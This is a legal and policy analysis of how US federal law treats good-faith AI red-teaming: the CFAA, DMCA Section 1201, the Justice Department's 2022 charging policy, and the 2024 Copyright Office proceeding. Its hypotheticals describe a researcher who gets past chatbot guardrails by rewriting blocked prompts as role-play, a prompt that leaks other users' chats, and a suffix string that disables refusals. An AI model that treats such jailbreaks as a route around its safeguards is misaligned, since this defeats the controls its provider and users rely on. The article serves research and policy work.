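# US Justice Department support for legal protection of good-faith AI red-teaming research

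## The two federal laws that AI red-teaming can break

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or produce harmful output in order to find and fix its flaws. AI companies pay people to do this, but academics and independent researchers also do it uninvited, which puts them at legal risk under two US federal laws from the 1980s and 1990s. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. The US Justice Department prosecutes crimes under both. In 2022 it told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, meaning tests for security flaws that avoid harm and serve mainly to improve security or safety. In 2024 its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in support of protecting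 AI research under Section 1201, but the Office refused a new exemption that October.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives discriminatory housing advice. The chatbot is a hosted AI service, meaning that the provider keeps the model on its own servers and she reaches it over the internet through an account. She sends it several hundred pairs of questions from would-be tenants, each pair identical except for a name that suggests the tenant's race, and compares the neighborhoods it recommends. Some questions are blocked by the chatbot's guardrails, which are the filters, hidden instructions and training that keep it from giving output its provider does not want. She rewrites the blocked questions as role-play, which makes them jailbreak prompts. The terms of service forbid this, and the provider bans her. She still has half of her questions to ask, so she opens a second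 account with a different email address and credit card and finishes the study.

She has broken a contract. Whether she has also broken a federal statute is much harder to say.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

*Cybercrime and the Law*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Berris, 2023), lists seven kinds of conduct that the CFAA prohibits. The one closest to the housing study, according to the statute's text on govinfo, is committed by anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". Most of those elements are easy to meet. Courts treat any computer connected to the internet as protected, and they count merely reading something on a screen as obtaining it. Prosecutors also don't have to show that the defendant meant to defraud or harm anyone, so whether someone has committed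 this offense depends almost entirely on whether the access was authorized.

A first offense of this kind carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted in furtherance of another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Companies can also sue. A provider like the one in the example would most likely qualify by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and the statute lets it count the cost of responding to the intrusion and assessing the damage. A few days of staff time spent investigating might be enough. Most published CFAA decisions come from such private suits, as Berris points out. Courts give the statute's words the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling in a dispute between two companies can determine what counts as a crime.

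Congress never defined "without authorization". Courts generally apply it to outsiders, who have no right to use the computer at all. Congress did define "exceeds authorized access", which applies to insiders who enter with permission and then obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about what that definition covered. Several held that a person exceeded authorized access by using a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden, which came close to making it a crime to ignore an employer's computer policy or a website's terms.

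*Van Buren v. United States* ended that disagreement. A Georgia police officer had searched a license-plate database in exchange for money, although he was allowed to use it only for police work. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction on June 3, 2021, by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* page, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off-limits to that person, such as files, folders or databases. The officer was entitled to access the database, so his bad motive did not matter under this statute. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* noted that the Justice Department itself had been pressing the losing interpretation. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* described the ruling as good news for anyone who has been untruthful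 on a dating website or checked sports scores on a work computer.

The CFAA question is easier for the housing researcher's first account. She had permission to use the chatbot, and the terms she broke were rules about how she could use it. Berris reads *Van Buren* as ruling out, in many respects, CFAA liability for merely breaching terms of service. Her second account is harder because she opened it after the provider had told her to leave. The Court described authorization as a gate that is either up or down, but a footnote left open whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies do too.

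Lower courts had reached different conclusions about when someone acts without authorization by May 2023, when Berris surveyed them. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company did not act without authorization when it copied data from public web pages after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, because a page open to everyone has no gate. The same year, a federal district court in Utah concluded that a user who violated terms of service and several cease-and-desist letters could be without authorization. Another district court, in New York, held that a chief executive lost authorization to use the company's computers when fired.

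A chatbot's login requirement distinguishes it from *hiQ*, but the provider gives an account to almost anyone with an email address and a credit card, and it gave the researcher one twice. A court could liken the ban to the firing, since both end a specific person's access. It could also hold that a valid login counts as authorization despite the ban. None of these rulings settles the question.

Another CFAA offense is knowingly transmitting information, code or a command and so intentionally causing damage without authorization. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A jailbreak prompt does not seem to impair a chatbot, because the chatbot is unchanged for the next user, though the prompt does resemble Berris's example of a hacker who makes a computer behave contrary to its owner's intentions. Automated testing heavy enough to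 slow the service for everybody else would fit the definition better, since one court found damage where a campaign of thousands of calls and emails had diminished a company's ability to use its own systems.

### Section 1201

Congress added Section 1201 to copyright law in 1998 to protect the locks that copyright owners put on digital works. As written, it bans getting past a lock, whatever the person does with the work afterwards. It can apply to chatbots because they run on computer programs, which copyright law can protect as literary works.

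The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, its online text of the statute, defines two key terms. A technical measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. A password prompt is the standard example. To circumvent such a measure is to descramble or decrypt the work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority.

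The chatbot's login page clearly fits the first definition. It is less clear that the researcher circumvented it, because she logged in the second time with a genuine password of her own. She did get around the guardrails in the everyday sense, but they may not fit the definition, because they block certain answers and leave the service itself open to her. The Copyright Office concluded in October 2024 that neither kind of conduct was likely to violate the section.

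A researcher who wrongly concluded that the DMCA allowed their testing could be sued by anyone injured by the violation. The DMCA has no $5,000 threshold like the CFAA's. Instead of proving an actual loss, a plaintiff may choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Red-teaming involves sending many prompts, and if a court counted 1,000 jailbreak prompts as 1,000 acts, damages would range from $200,000 to $2.5 million. The court may reduce the award for someone who had no reason to know that the conduct was unlawful, and it must waive damages for a nonprofit educational institution that proves the same.

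A violation of Section 1201 is a crime only when the person acts willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty for a first offense is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both double for later offenses. The criminal provision exempts nonprofit educational institutions. Prosecutors are therefore unlikely to target a university study of housing advice, but a consultant who sells red-teaming services, or a freelancer who hopes for a reward for reporting a flaw, faces more risk. The reach of Section 1201 matters to the Justice Department because it affects whom prosecutors could charge. The department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS), part of the Criminal Division, works on both hacking and copyright crime.

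Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into the section, including one for security testing. That exception permits good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", but only with the authorization of the computer's owner or operator, which the banned researcher lacks. It also doesn't apply if the testing breaks another law, and Congress specifically named the CFAA, so a researcher found to have violated the CFAA would lose this defense under the second statute.

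### How the Librarian of Congress grants an exemption

In 1998 a House committee worried that a flat ban would block lawful uses of copyrighted works, so Congress added what the committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may lift the ban for particular classes of works and uses. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the procedure and applies it to AI research.

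Members of the public start the process by petitioning the Copyright Office. Supporters and opponents file comments, and the Office holds hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, must consult the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) and comment on its views, but may disagree with them. The Register then sends a recommendation to the Librarian, who decides. The statute gives the Justice Department no role in the process, so CCIPS took part by letter.

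In the most recent round, the Office called for petitions in June 2023 and received eleven for new or expanded exemptions, according to the Librarian's final rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (Federal Register, 2024). The Office held hearings in April 2024, and the rule took effect on October 28 of that year.

The burden falls on those who want the exemption. The record as a whole must show, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that:

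- the class includes at least some works under copyright;
- the proposed use is likely to be noninfringing, since the Register gives no benefit of the doubt where the law is unclear;
- the ban on circumvention, and not something else, causes the difficulty;
- users suffer real adverse effects now, or probably will within three years.

The third requirement is the difficult one for AI researchers. If the provider would ban the housing researcher regardless of Section 1201, and the ban is what stops her work, exempting her from Section 1201 does not restore her account.

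Exemptions last three years, so those granted in October 2024 run until October 2027. Supporters must petition again to renew them, though this has been fairly easy since the Copyright Office simplified the process in 2018. In the 2024 round, the Register recommended renewing all 25 exemptions that supporters had asked to keep, including one for good-faith security research.

### Whom each protection binds

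Researchers and lawyers use "safe harbor" to mean any rule or promise that protects a researcher who meets its conditions. Safe harbors vary greatly in strength because they bind different people.

| Protection | Who grants it | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging policy | The Justice Department | Federal prosecutors | Private suits and state prosecutions; the Department can also change the policy |
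| Statutory exception | Congress | Prosecutors, private plaintiffs and courts | Claims under other laws, and any conduct outside its conditions |
| Temporary exemption | The Librarian of Congress | Prosecutors, private plaintiffs and courts, but only on the ban on circumvention | CFAA and contract claims, and the separate ban on supplying circumvention tools |
| Promise not to sue | A company | That company | Prosecutions, suits by other companies, and account bans unless the promise covers them |

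A charging policy would remove the housing researcher's fear of federal prison, but the provider could still sue. All fifty states also have their own computer crime laws, and a federal policy does not bind the officials who enforce them.

How much a company's promise protects a researcher depends on its wording. A provider's promise not to sue does not change whether the testing is legal. Authorizing the testing offers more protection, because the main CFAA offense requires a lack of authorization and circumvention requires the absence of the copyright owner's authority. But authorization helps only with systems the provider controls. HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, told the U.S. Copyright Office that the owner of an AI system may invite outside testing while businesses that run their own copies of it do not.

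### Security flaws and trustworthiness flaws

Much of the existing protection depends on the word "security". If a prompt makes the chatbot reveal another customer's private conversations, that is clearly a security flaw, and testing for it is security research. But if the chatbot's housing advice steers tenants with certain names toward poorer neighborhoods, the system is working as built and giving bad answers, without any break-in or leak. Looking for faults of this sort is AI trustworthiness research, which covers bias, discrimination, infringement and other harmful output, whether or not a security flaw is involved.

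Some faults arguably involve both bias and security. For example, a short string of odd text, pasted after any question, could reliably switch off a chatbot's refusal to rank tenants by race. The output would be discriminatory, and the string would also let an outsider defeat a control that the provider added deliberately. NTIA went further in 2024, suggesting that biased or discriminatory output might itself qualify as a "security flaw or vulnerability" under the existing exemption for security research. The Register declined to adopt that interpretation. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's owner or operator, so a researcher whom the provider has banned would struggle to use it even if her work counted as security research.

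## The 2022 policy against charging good-faith security research

On May 19, 2022, less than a year after *Van Buren* narrowed the CFAA, the Justice Department issued a new charging policy for the statute. A charging policy is an internal instruction on when prosecutors should bring charges, and it does not change the law. The new policy is section *9-48.000* of the Justice Manual, the Department's handbook for its lawyers. It replaced the Attorney General's memo *Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters* (2014). The public first saw that memo two years after it took effect, during a lawsuit challenging the CFAA, according to The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016).

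In the Justice Department's press release announcing the 2022 policy, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith computer security research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* likewise described the change as making a longstanding informal position official.

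The protection for researchers is the last of eight factors that prosecutors must consider, in addition to the usual ones, when deciding whether a CFAA case serves a substantial federal interest. The other seven are matters of degree, such as the sensitivity of the system, the harm done and the value of deterring others, but the eighth is closer to an instruction. Prosecutors "should decline prosecution" if the available evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith security research. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (WSGR, 2022) notes that this covers research that technically violates the CFAA.

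### The definition of good-faith security research

The first condition is that the researcher must be acting in good faith and must access the computer "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. This limits both the reason for the access and the kind of fault the researcher may look for. A study of a chatbot's political slant would probably not meet this condition, however carefully the researcher ran it.

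The research must also be done "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". "Designed" refers to the researcher's plan and precautions. Someone who tests with dummy accounts at a modest pace but crashes the service anyway has a better claim to good faith than someone who experiments on live customer data and happens to hurt nobody.

Finally, the researcher must use the resulting information "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the type of device, machine or online service tested, or of its users. This use is meant to benefit the whole class of services, so publishing a flaw that affects many chatbots can qualify even if it embarrasses the company whose chatbot the researcher tested. The word "primarily" also allows other uses.

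The Department took this definition from copyright law. Under the policy, prosecutors should apply the definition that the Register of Copyrights recommended in October 2021 for the Section 1201 exemption for security research, but the Department's restatement differs from the original. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) referred to accessing a "computer program" in an "environment" designed to avoid harm, and to promoting the security of devices or machines. The Department changed "computer program" to "computer" and "environment" to "manner", added online services, and dropped a condition about copyright infringement. Of these changes, adding online services helps AI researchers most, because a hosted chatbot is more obviously a service than a device.

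Because of the shared origin, prosecutors can consult the Register's reading of some of the vaguer words, although it does not bind them. She concluded that "solely" does not rule out teaching, academic dialogue or scholarship that follows from the research. She found it implausible that a court would read "primarily" as "only", as petitioners had feared. She also read "security flaw or vulnerability" to include features that may expose personal information, even deliberate ones such as weak default passwords. CCIPS, the Department's own computer crime section, had argued in the same proceeding for keeping "solely" and "primarily", and the Department then adopted both limits in its policy.

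The Department did not adopt the exemption's requirement that the device be lawfully acquired or that its owner or operator give permission. Such a requirement would have made little sense, because a person with permission has not committed the main CFAA offense. A researcher without permission might therefore avoid a CFAA charge but still fall outside the Section 1201 exemption. Because the policy cites a particular page of the 2021 document, broadening the exemption later would not automatically broaden the policy.

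### Who decides whether to charge

Prosecutors must consult CCIPS before bringing any CFAA charge. The Department wants this consultation to be "substantive." CCIPS looks for factual, legal and policy problems, helps avoid conflicts with cases in other districts, and reviews how the case relates to national priorities. During the investigation, prosecutors should also consult their own district's computer crime specialist, though the policy describes this only as best practice. If a case affects national security, they must also consult the Department's National Security Division.

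CCIPS can advise against a charge but cannot block it. If prosecutors want to go ahead despite its written recommendation, they must first inform the office of the Deputy Attorney General, the Department's second-ranking official. They also need that office's approval to charge someone with exceeding authorized access, but not to charge someone with access without authorization. The safeguard is therefore weaker for someone like the housing researcher, whose greatest legal risk comes from returning after a ban, which prosecutors would probably treat as access without authorization.

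### Breaking terms of service

A separate part of the policy protects people whether or not they are doing research. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access merely for violating the terms of a web service that is available to the general public. This includes services that let people register, free or for a fee, "without human intervention", which describes most consumer chatbots. The Department's examples of conduct that is not enough for a charge include:

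- embellishing a dating profile when the site's terms forbid it;
- opening accounts for invented people on job, housing or rental sites;
- going by a pseudonym on a social network whose rules forbid it;
- checking sports scores or paying bills on a work computer.

Prosecutors also may not argue that a user's permission ended automatically when the user broke a rule. For an "exceeds authorized access" charge, code or configuration must divide the computer into areas, and the defendant must have entered an area that was completely off-limits. The Department gives getting into another customer's account as an example of a case it could still bring.

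Permission can end when the company expressly withdraws it. One example in the policy is an unambiguous written cease-and-desist message. Once a person has received and understood it, the Department will treat that person as unauthorized. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to this on the day of the announcement. It said that Facebook and LinkedIn had sent such letters to researchers and journalists whose access they disliked, and that companies should not be able to turn weaker opponents into potential federal criminals. EFF wanted the Department to require proof that a defendant had defeated a technological restriction. The Department did not adopt that requirement, and under its policy a technical barrier can help show a defendant's knowledge even if it failed to keep anyone out.

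### Three AI cases

Suppose a tester finds that a certain prompt makes a chatbot reveal parts of other customers' conversations. The terms-of-service rule may not help him, since reading other people's chats resembles getting into their accounts. But the research definition fits him well, because a leak of private data is a security flaw on any ordinary reading, and the Register's 2021 explanation supports that reading. His protection would depend largely on how he confirmed the leak. He would have a strong claim if he planted test conversations in two accounts of his own, retrieved one account's conversation from the other and reported the problem. Downloading thousands of strangers' conversations to make the story more dramatic would make it hard for him to show that he had designed the work to avoid harm.

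The housing researcher is looking for discriminatory advice, which is a trustworthiness fault and probably not a "security flaw or vulnerability", so the research definition is unlikely to cover her. But the terms-of-service rule probably covered her while she was using her first account. Anyone could register for the chatbot, she stayed within her own account, and her invented tenants are much like the fictional accounts on housing websites that the Department says it will not charge people for creating. A prosecutor might argue that her jailbreak prompts took her past a technical barrier, but that argument looks weak because guardrails do not separate one file, account or database from another.

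Her second account is riskier. If the ban notice clearly told her to stop using the service, the Department would consider her unauthorized from then on, and prosecutors could use the notice to prove that she knew it. If the notice only closed one account for a breach of the terms, she could argue that the company had never expressly withdrawn her permission. EFF (2022) noted that a court had reaffirmed that owners of sites that are not fully public can invoke the CFAA after giving a user personal notice. The other seven factors would still weigh against prosecuting her, since she obtained nothing sensitive, harmed nobody and was not furthering another crime. But prosecutors would have to use their own judgment, without the direct instruction to decline that protects the tester who found the leak.

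Suppose someone else finds the same leak and demands $50,000 from the provider to keep quiet. The policy specifically excludes looking for security holes in order to extort the owners. He would probably lose its protection even if he began honestly and thought of the money later, because he would then be using the information mainly to enrich himself. Accepting a reward that the company offers for reporting flaws is different, because the company gets the information and can fix the problem.

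### Objections to the policy

Under its last paragraph, the policy is solely guidance for government attorneys and creates no right enforceable in litigation with the United States. A researcher charged contrary to the policy therefore could not get the case dismissed on that ground alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the policy "only an agreement for the DOJ to exercise restraint". The policy is most useful before charges are filed, when a researcher's lawyer can raise it with prosecutors, who must consult the department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section.

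Private lawsuits are probably a larger problem for researchers than federal prosecution. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warned that the revision does not affect civil liability under the CFAA or state laws, and questioned how much it would change the Department's behavior. The best evidence on that last point comes from Leonard Bailey, who then headed the cybersecurity unit in CCIPS and helped develop the policy. In SC Media's *The (still) unanswered questions around the CFAA and 'good faith' security research*, he said a review of the Department's cases over the previous decade had found only one CFAA prosecution of a security researcher for doing security research. Talking to researchers persuaded him that they had a legitimate complaint about companies rather than federal prosecutors.

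The review counted prosecutions, but an investigation or the possibility of a charge can also deter people. Still, a survey that HackerOne submitted to the Copyright Office supports Bailey's view. Nearly two-thirds of hackers said they had found bugs and chosen not to report them, and 38 percent blamed threatening legal language on the organization's website. Companies can ease that fear themselves, for example by adopting the voluntary framework for AI research described in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026).

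State lawmakers have shown little sign of giving good-faith AI red-teaming legal protection. Disclose.io, a group that follows security research policy, examined ten state frontier AI bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate AI developers, and none includes a safe harbor even for AI-assisted security research.

EFF also objected that a future administration could rescind the policy at any time. Bailey conceded this was "a fair concern" but urged researchers to "take the W", since the Department now agreed with them in principle. Only Congress could give them more durable protection, and he said it was surprisingly hard to write a statutory exemption without creating a loophole for people acting in bad faith. Rapid7's senior director for public policy also thought the criticism was fair, but cautioned that Congress might not produce a result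 as good.

The dispute over "solely" matters to anyone who does security research for a living. EFF asked whether the word excludes hackers who report a vulnerability but also get paid, speak about it at a conference or have some other secondary motive. The Register's reading partly answers this by allowing for teaching and scholarship, but it does not mention pay or reputation. A sensible prosecutor would separate the purpose of the access from the motive for doing the work, so a paid tester who enters a system only to look for flaws would have a single purpose. But the text does not draw that distinction, so researchers have to trust prosecutors to draw it.

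Mixed purposes are a harder problem in AI red-teaming. One set of prompts can test a chatbot for both leaked data and racial bias, and testing for bias may not count as security research. Under a strict reading of "solely," the researcher could lose protection for the whole study. She could reduce that risk by running the two tests separately and recording the purpose of each.

### Whether the policy still stands

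The Department had not withdrawn the policy as of late 2026. In May 2026, the Justice Manual's text still carried the note "updated May 2022" and matched the version issued in May 2022 except for some cross-references on national security. Disclose.io's bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in April that the Department was keeping the policy despite pressure for statutory protection. On October 2, Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quoted the policy's requirement that prosecutors prove a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and treated it as current.

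The policy remains in the manual. The 2022 press release now carries a notice that it is archived and may be outdated, but the notice applies to the announcement, not the policy. The Department's newest AI guidance, issued on December 3, 2026, concerns how prosecutors will judge companies' control of their own AI systems. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance creates no new legal obligations, and she mentions no change for outside researchers.

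## The Justice Department's 2024 case for protecting AI research

The 2022 policy gives little protection to researchers who look for bias instead of security flaws. In April 2024, the Justice Department supported protecting them too, but under Section 1201 rather than the CFAA. Its computer crime section, CCIPS, wrote to the Copyright Office, which was considering a petition to exempt AI research from that section's ban on circumvention.

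### How a petition about bias grew

Jonathan Weiss filed the petition, which asked that researchers be allowed to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no legal wording. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, he also filed no initial comment and did not take part in the hearings, so other supporters worked out the details.

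Three organizations filed comments in the first round: HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (founded by Harley Geiger) and OpenPolicy. They argued that the exemption should cover other harmful output as well as bias. Weiss agreed, and gave copyright infringement, synthetic content and sexual imagery as examples. The Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy also wanted the exemption to cover AI systems that don't generate anything, such as facial recognition. The Council first called all this "alignment" research. A group of academics, including researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, preferred "trustworthiness" as the broader and more common term, and the Council adopted it.

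The transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) records concerns about testing AI systems. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student who spoke for the academics, said that his lab at MIT had thought about testing a company's AI systems. The lab read the terms of service and emailed the company, which never replied. Its members still feared legal liability, especially if they lost their account and opened another. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne said that testers hired to examine a company's product may find a flaw in the underlying language model, which belongs to someone else, and that there was some concern about whether to report such flaws.

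The final version of the request appeared in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum filed in August. It proposed a new exemption for good-faith testing of AI systems for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". Most of its conditions came from the existing exemption for security research. For example, testers would have to work in an environment designed to avoid harm and use what they learned mainly to make the system more trustworthy.

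The petitioners also kept the requirement that research be done on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner or operator. This was odd because, as written, the requirement would have excluded researchers whom a provider had banned, including the one studying housing advice.

### What CCIPS recommended

CCIPS sent its letter, signed by its chief, John T. Lynch Jr., on April 15, 2024, two days before the hearing. The most important passage contains two requests and appears in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), the advice that NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, gave the Copyright Office.

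CCIPS believed that the existing exemption already covered many kinds of research into the security and integrity of AI models, and asked the Office to consider clarifying this. It also recognized that the exemption might be too narrow for research outside security, and asked the Office to consider "how best to clarify or amend the existing exemptions" to cover research into bias and other harmful or unlawful output.

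The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers overstated the letter's support when they said that CCIPS "unequivocally" supported their proposed exemption. CCIPS endorsed the result they wanted, writing that research on harmful output "should be similarly exempted" from the circumvention rules, but it left the means to the U.S. Copyright Office. The passages the groups quoted do not adopt their wording or ask for a separate exemption. The Office understated CCIPS's position when it summarized the letter as stressing the value of research into trustworthiness and safety, without mentioning the recommendation.

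On October 2, 2024, the head of the Department's Criminal Division, Nicole M. Argentieri, said the division had supported CCIPS's recommendation that the Copyright Office "consider clarifying its exemption for good-faith security research" (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*). The clarified exemption would cover research on AI systems, including research into bias and other harmful output. She did not mention creating a new exemption or amending the existing one.

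The Office could have clarified the existing exemption only if it accepted that the words "security flaw or vulnerability" can already include biased output. Otherwise, it would have had to amend the wording. The petitioners' route would have left the security exemption unchanged and added a second one with its own definition. CCIPS's approach was simpler for researchers who test for leaks and bias together, because they could have relied on one rule. Its procedural weakness was that nobody had petitioned to expand the existing exemption.

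Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Office on May 24. Like CCIPS, he wanted to build on the existing exemption, but he was more specific. He asked the Office to consider expanding it to "both security and safety flaws or vulnerabilities", with safety defined to include bias and other harmful output. The exemption already used the word "safety", but only in describing what researchers should do with their results. Warner would have added it to the description of the flaws they may look for. He also asked for clear signs of good faith in any exemption. Weiss told FedScoop that he did not care whether the Office expanded the old exemption or created a new one, as long as researchers were protected.

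The Department could have protected the same researchers from CFAA charges on its own. Its charging policy also uses the phrase "security flaw or vulnerability", and the Department could have added bias and harmful output but has not. Argentieri also did not promise that prosecutors would refrain from bringing charges under Section 1201, which the policy does not cover.

### The argument and its weak points

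CCIPS and Argentieri defended AI research mainly by comparing it with computer security research, which CCIPS credited with helping to protect systems the public relies on. Argentieri added that the Criminal Division had long encouraged vulnerability disclosure programs, through which organizations receive reports of flaws from outsiders. But the success of those programs mostly supports testing that owners welcome, and owners of AI systems often don't welcome it. An example Geiger gave at the hearing partly addresses this problem. He said Google's Project Zero team finds flaws in other companies' software and reports them to the owners. His example shows that uninvited testing can help, but not how much it contributed to past improvements in security.

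CCIPS wrote that research into harmful AI output could serve "a similar, critical, role", and it counted studies of bias, unlawful output and manipulation as red-teaming. The comparison is weakest for hosted chatbots. Someone who buys a device can usually take it apart without affecting anyone else, but heavy testing of a hosted service uses computing capacity that other customers need. Steven Englund, who represented film, music, video game and news associations at the hearing, made this point against the petitioners. Longpre replied that the researchers he knew paid for their accounts and used the systems normally. That is a fair answer for the housing study, which used a few hundred questions, but less so for automated attacks that send many thousands of prompts.

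AI bias can also be harder to repair than a security hole. A programmer can often close a particular hole and check that it stays closed, but a developer who corrects one biased answer may find the same bias in the next. This makes any single AI test less conclusive than a security test, but it is also a reason for more people to do more testing.

Argentieri then treated harmful output as deserving the same attention as intrusion. Good-faith research, she said, can protect against "potentially serious harms to individual rights". Discriminatory housing advice, for example, could easily hurt a tenant more than a stolen password would. But people with different politics will disagree about which of a chatbot's answers are harmful, whereas almost everyone would call a leaked password a flaw. Under a loose definition of harm, anyone with a grievance against a chatbot could claim to be doing protected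 research. In his letter, Warner stressed research showing how failures increase the risk of "physical or psychological harm", which suggests one way to narrow the definition. The conditions about method and purpose would also exclude some people with grievances, whatever they thought of the output.

Argentieri's last premise was that good-faith research "can coexist with the statutes we enforce". A company under attack may be unable to tell who is acting in good faith. Morgan Reed, president of the App Association, a software trade group, told the U.S. Copyright Office that a red-teamer who gives no warning is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker". Geiger answered that companies could still block anyone they liked, because the exemption would only remove liability under Section 1201 afterwards. Reed accepted that description but still doubted that the Copyright Office was the right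 place to provide such protection.

Prosecutors have more time than a company under attack, but they still have to infer a tester's motive from the evidence. Publication makes their job harder, because a jailbreak prompt in a research paper works equally well for a criminal. Argentieri warned that criminals exploit open-source models to build chatbots that write phishing emails and malicious code. She said only that much outside research "can be lawful", and invited researchers to tell the Department about their concerns over criminal statutes and red-teaming.

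The Justice Department makes a stronger case that AI research deserves protection than that Section 1201 impedes it. All of these premises could be true even if the real obstacles were account bans and contracts, as the Copyright Office later concluded.

### The promised disclosure framework

Argentieri also announced that CCIPS was revising its Vulnerability Disclosure Framework, a 2017 guide that helps organizations set up programs for receiving reports of flaws. The original covered ordinary IT systems and potential problems under the CFAA. The revision would add flaws in AI systems and potential problems under intellectual property law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Readout of the Criminal Division’s Symposium on Artificial Intelligence* repeated that the division would consult outsiders on the update.

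Better advice to companies could encourage them to authorize testing and promise not to close researchers' accounts, protections that a copyright exemption cannot provide. But companies are free to ignore the advice. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that researchers doubted whether leading AI companies would follow through on protecting good-faith research. More than 350 researchers had already signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor.

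HackerOne later pressed the Department to explain how its good-faith research policy applied to AI. Johnson reported that by January 2026 the company had decided that industry should act without further guidance from the Department. Cohen told him that the 2022 policy had given security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". When HackerOne explains its safe harbors to companies, it cites the Department's framework as support for the idea. It uses the framework's original title and does not mention any revision.

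### What companies can promise instead

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The following month, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues, proposed legal language for companies to adopt and a standard form for reporting AI flaws. A standard report makes it easier for a company to reproduce the problem. It may also help the researcher show good faith, because someone who carefully documents a flaw for the developer probably wants it fixed.

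HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. Organizations that adopt it declare good-faith AI testing authorized and promise not to take legal action over it. The safe harbor covers probing a model's behavior, looking for unintended output and bypassing safety measures, so protection does not depend on whether bias counts as a security flaw. According to Johnson, adopters also commit to supporting researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized research.

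HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in every new program, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Once a company opts in, only HackerOne can turn the AI safe harbor off. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively.

Adopting the safe harbor does not change which systems a company has opened to testing. If a rental website's program covers its listings pages but not its chatbot, a researcher should not assume that she may test the chatbot. Even if the program does cover the chatbot, the promise binds only the website. If the chatbot runs on another company's model and her jailbreak prompts break that company's terms, that company could still ban or sue her. The website would have to support her, but it could not make the other company drop its claim. This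 resembles the problem Cohen described to the Copyright Office in 2024.

The largest developers have preferred to set their own terms for outside testing. In January 2026, Johnson found that OpenAI selected outside red-teamers through an application process and commissioned their work, and ran a separate program for researchers studying safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith security research as testing for the "sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, which might not include a study of housing bias. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish what they found, but asked to coordinate the timing. Researchers who fit one of these programs have a clearer position than those who test uninvited, but the company decides who takes part and what they may study.

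## The Copyright Office's answer of October 2024

The Copyright Office agreed with CCIPS that research into harmful AI output is valuable, but it recommended against the exemption because it concluded that Section 1201 was not hindering that research. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, gave her reasons in a recommendation dated October 18, 2024. The Librarian of Congress adopted it in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

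### Narrowing the request

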